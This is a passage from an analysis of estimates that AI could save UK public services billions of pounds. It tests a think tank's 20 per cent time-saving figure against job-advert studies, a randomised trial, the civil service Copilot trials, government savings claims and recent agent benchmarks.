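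AI would have to save almost half the time on every supported activity to turn the Turing study's 41 per cent into TBI's 20 per cent. If it saved a quarter, the total would be about 10 per cent. The Turing figure is therefore compatible with TBI's estimate, but also with one half the size. At most, it supports TBI's other figure, that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of tasks. Even so, education had the highest share in the Turing study, whereas TBI described it in November as having more limited exposure.

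A study of civil service job adverts bears more directly on savings. In *Beyond Automation*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) took 1.54 million tasks from adverts for 193,497 vacancies between 2019 and 2024 and used a language model to score each task's exposure to AI. Most of the team worked at the Government Digital Service (GDS), the government's central technology unit. Because the tasks are British and come from individual posts, the researchers didn't have to assume, as TBI did, that everyone in an occupation does the same work. They found that seemingly identical jobs could differ a good deal in exposure.

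But job adverts are an imperfect guide to what people do at work, and these over-represent senior jobs. The median salary in the data is £42,776, compared with £33,980 across the civil service. DWP, the benefits department, employs 16 per cent of civil servants but placed only 3 per cent of the adverts. Because the study also used a language model for scoring, it can't validate TBI's use of one.

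Its most useful result is the split between cost savings and productivity gains. Ledingham and colleagues estimated that about 18 per cent of the jobs were exposed enough for AI to do them entirely, which would cut costs by £1.1 billion. In most of the others, staff would keep their jobs and spend the freed time on more valuable work, a productivity gain worth £5.2 billion. Cost savings are about a sixth of the total, whereas TBI counted all of its £41 billion as a cut in the wage bill. The split depends on the researchers' decision to treat a job as fully automatable only if it scored at least 80. A lower threshold would put more jobs in the cost-cutting group.

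### A randomised trial

In a pilot described in *AI and the future of work*, the AI Security Institute directly measured how long tasks took. It recruited 500 people online and spread four tasks among them, each based on an O*NET work activity common to many occupations. It chose at random who could use a leading language model from early 2025 and who had to work without AI.

People with AI scored 25 per cent higher and earned 61 per cent more points per minute. Points per minute is the score divided by the time taken, so these gains imply that people with AI took roughly 22 per cent less time, which is close to TBI's estimate of a fifth. The difference in time was not statistically significant, because the trial was too small to distinguish a saving of that size from chance.

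The results also varied a lot by task. AI cut the time people took to interpret information for others by 42 per cent. It improved the quality of work by 22 to 23 per cent when people monitored a process or drafted technical specifications, but didn't clearly change the time they took. It had no clear effect on time or quality when they organised and planned work. The answers were graded by AI, which agreed less well with human graders on the planning task than on the other three.

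The result is mixed for TBI's estimate. Participants often benefited by producing better work, which the estimate leaves out. But the exercises were self-contained and needed no specialist knowledge, and participants were not doing their own jobs. The AI Security Institute says it can't yet tell whether such gains would add up to a large improvement across a whole occupation.

### Copilot in government offices

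The largest body of evidence from actual public-sector work concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The Government Digital Service ran a trial in 12 government organisations from October to December 2024, with 20,000 licences. According to its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6 per cent of the working day, less than a third of the saving TBI estimated.

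GDS relied on users' own estimates of the time they saved and did not time their work. Users chose a band, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour, and GDS averaged the midpoints, counting the top band as 60 minutes. That cap may make the average too low. But only 7,115 people answered the survey, and they seem to have been keener users than the rest, which may make it too high. Two per cent of them had never used Copilot, whereas about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. The government nevertheless seems to have applied the average to all 20,000 licence holders when it announced that the savings were equivalent to a year's work by 1,130 people.

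The Department for Business and Trade collected more detail for *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Of its 1,000 licence holders, 300 kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Analysts then counted the time as a loss if nobody used Copilot's output, or if the person had only done the task because Copilot was there. This reduced the average saving on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to half an hour, and turned a 1.5-hour saving on generating images into a half-hour loss.

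Multiplying the adjusted averages by the number of times people recorded each task gives about 600 hours over the week. That is two hours per person, or roughly 25 minutes a day, which is very close to the cross-government figure. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures come from people's own guesses, and 82 per cent of the diarists had volunteered for the pilot.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and had an analyst mark the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

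| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

So few people took part that differences in skill could explain any of these gaps. The Excel result is still a reason for caution, because the diarists had reported saving more than half an hour each time they used Copilot for data analysis. The slides took less time but were so inaccurate that somebody would have had to correct them.

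The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. But measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, and the department collected little data on it.

DWP (2026) had the strongest design of the three because it included a comparison group. It asked 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. This appears to be the average saving on each task rather than the total for the day. DWP defines it as an average across the eight tasks, and its separate estimates for them, which range from 9 to 26 minutes, average 19.

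Adding up the eight estimates gives 155 minutes a day, well above TBI's 89. But when DWP asked users directly about their total saving, only 30 per cent said they saved more than an hour, and about 10 per cent reported no saving. Treating their answers the way GDS did gives an average of about 37 minutes, or 8 per cent of the day.

The 19-minute figure also depends heavily on DWP's adjustment for people's interest in AI. Without it, the gap between users and non-users was 10 to 12 minutes. DWP reasoned that enthusiasts might spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving. But it asked about interest only after people had used Copilot, and it acknowledges that using the tool may have changed their answers. It also had no measurements from before the trial and did not allocate licences at random.

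Taken at face value, the trial results suggest that users saved around 6 to 8 per cent of their time. But Copilot is only one of the many tools in TBI's estimate, and these users were still learning to use it. A system built to process benefit claims might save far more than an assistant that drafts emails. However, the trials mostly covered office work, where TBI expected AI to do best. They provide little evidence about the most junior clerical staff, who may have the most routine work, because only 14 people in the lowest civil service grade answered the GDS survey and DWP gave no licences to frontline staff.

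Small time savings are also hard to turn into money. If each person saves 26 minutes a day, it takes 17 people to free up one full-time post, and a manager can't easily combine their spare minutes into a job that can be cut. At DWP, 89 per cent of the users who described what they did with the time said they had put it into other work. That may well have improved services, but it would not have reduced the wage bill.

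### The government's £45 billion

In January 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a savings estimate similar to TBI's. Its *State of digital government review* put the unrealised savings and productivity benefits of full digitisation at more than £45 billion a year, or 4 to 7 per cent of public-sector spending. The figure covers more than AI. It includes £36 billion from simplifying and automating work, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.

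Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* used a letter from the minister Feryal Clark to trace the calculation. Officials took an internal analysis by the Central Digital and Data Office, which covered central government, the NHS and the police, and scaled it up to the whole public sector. The £36 billion was the low end of a range that went up to £72 billion, and the letter gave no date for achieving any of it.

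None of the published explanations mentions TBI. If anything, the government's work may have influenced TBI's. TBI and Faculty based their May 2024 estimate on a government digital unit's figure of about a third of tasks. Clark wrote that AI could reduce baseline spending by 31 per cent, so the two figures probably share a source. The July paper used its own task ratings and is more independent, but a range of £36 billion to £72 billion is too wide to confirm the paper's £41 billion estimate.

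The government's estimate also depends on the bold assumption that technology could automate all routine tasks and 10 per cent of the others. DSIT told MPs about this assumption, according to the technology site Fudzilla. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, replied: "I don't know what a routine task is." Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, called the method "perfectly good" but also "a guess", Computer Weekly reported.

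Ministers have been vague about how much of the money would be cashable, meaning that it would reduce spending. In a written answer of April 2025, the government said that it expected a "sizable proportion" to be cashable but gave no percentage (*Electronic Government*, Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Treasury left the £45 billion out of its June 2025 Spending Review. Its chief secretary, Darren Jones, explained in another answer that the figure was a long-term estimate of potential benefits (*Public Sector*, Parallel Parliament, 2025).

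In *Rewiring the state* (2026), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed hype among the barriers to digital government and gave the unsupported £45 billion claims as the example. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since decided to break up DSIT (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*), so other departments will take over the target.

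### Jobs and savings so far

There is no sign yet in the civil service of the staff cuts that would produce TBI's savings. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that the civil service grew by 1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, to 520,440 people, after growing by 3.8 per cent the year before. This is only a partial picture, because the civil service is less than a tenth of the public sector. TBI suggested cutting half a million posts in this parliament, which is almost as many as there are in the whole civil service.

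These numbers don't refute TBI's estimate, because its first target is a net saving of £10 billion a year by the end of this parliament, which may not end until 2029.

The estimate may be difficult to check against later evidence. In July 2025 the Treasury said it had made no central assessment of the costs and savings of AI in each public service, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending, found in the UK Parliament report *Government services* that departments don't have to identify the detailed costs of individual services. Without those costs, nobody can say how much cheaper AI has made a service. In a letter to the head of the National Audit Office, the chair of the Office for Value for Money quoted a finding of "little evidence of rigorous internal follow-up" on efficiencies that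 departments had promised.

Evidence from the wider labour market is just as unsettled. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) reviewed studies in which job adverts fell faster in occupations more exposed to AI. In one British study, adverts fell by 3.9 per cent for each standard step up in exposure, then returned to their original level after about 20 months. The assessment concluded that such patterns didn't show that AI was the cause, because higher interest rates hit many of the same industries. A detailed Danish study found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even among people who used AI every day.

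The UK government also warned that researchers had not extensively validated exposure indices against real outcomes. It found limited robust evidence that firms using AI were more productive overall, although 56 per cent of AI-using firms in one survey said AI had made them more productive.

### AI since mid-2024

All the trials above tested fairly old AI. The Copilot trials had ended by March 2025, and the AI Security Institute used a model from early 2025. TBI based its main figures on AI as it stood in mid-2024, and AI has improved a great deal since.

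The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives some idea of how much AI has improved. The researchers gave AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort, had reached 41.3 per cent.

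A rise like that can mean that AI saves time where it previously wasted it. Suppose an office gives all such projects to an agent, has someone check each result, and redoes the failures from scratch. The share of time saved is then the success rate minus the time spent checking, measured as a share of the time the work would take without AI. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, an agent that succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time adds 17.5 per cent to the time the office spends, while one that succeeds 41.3 per cent of the time saves about 21 per cent. Some tasks that GPT-4 rightly rated as beyond AI in 2024 may therefore offer savings now, and an estimate made today with the same method could well be higher than TBI's.

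This raises the limit on what is technically possible, but it doesn't show that a benefits office has saved any time. A freelance project comes with a brief and ends when the client accepts the work, whereas a benefits decision needs access to the claimant's records and an official who will answer for it at a tribunal. Many of those records are in old systems. At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* session in October 2025, its chair, Chi Onwurah, cited DSIT's estimate that between 10 and 60 per cent of systems were outdated.

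Any savings also depend on staff using the tools. At the time of the government's January 2026 assessment, fewer than a third of employees used AI even in firms that had adopted it. The AI Security Institute plans to test agents on its work tasks with minimal human input, which should show how much of that work agents can now do. Measuring how much time this saves a department will require timing its staff as they use current models on their own cases.
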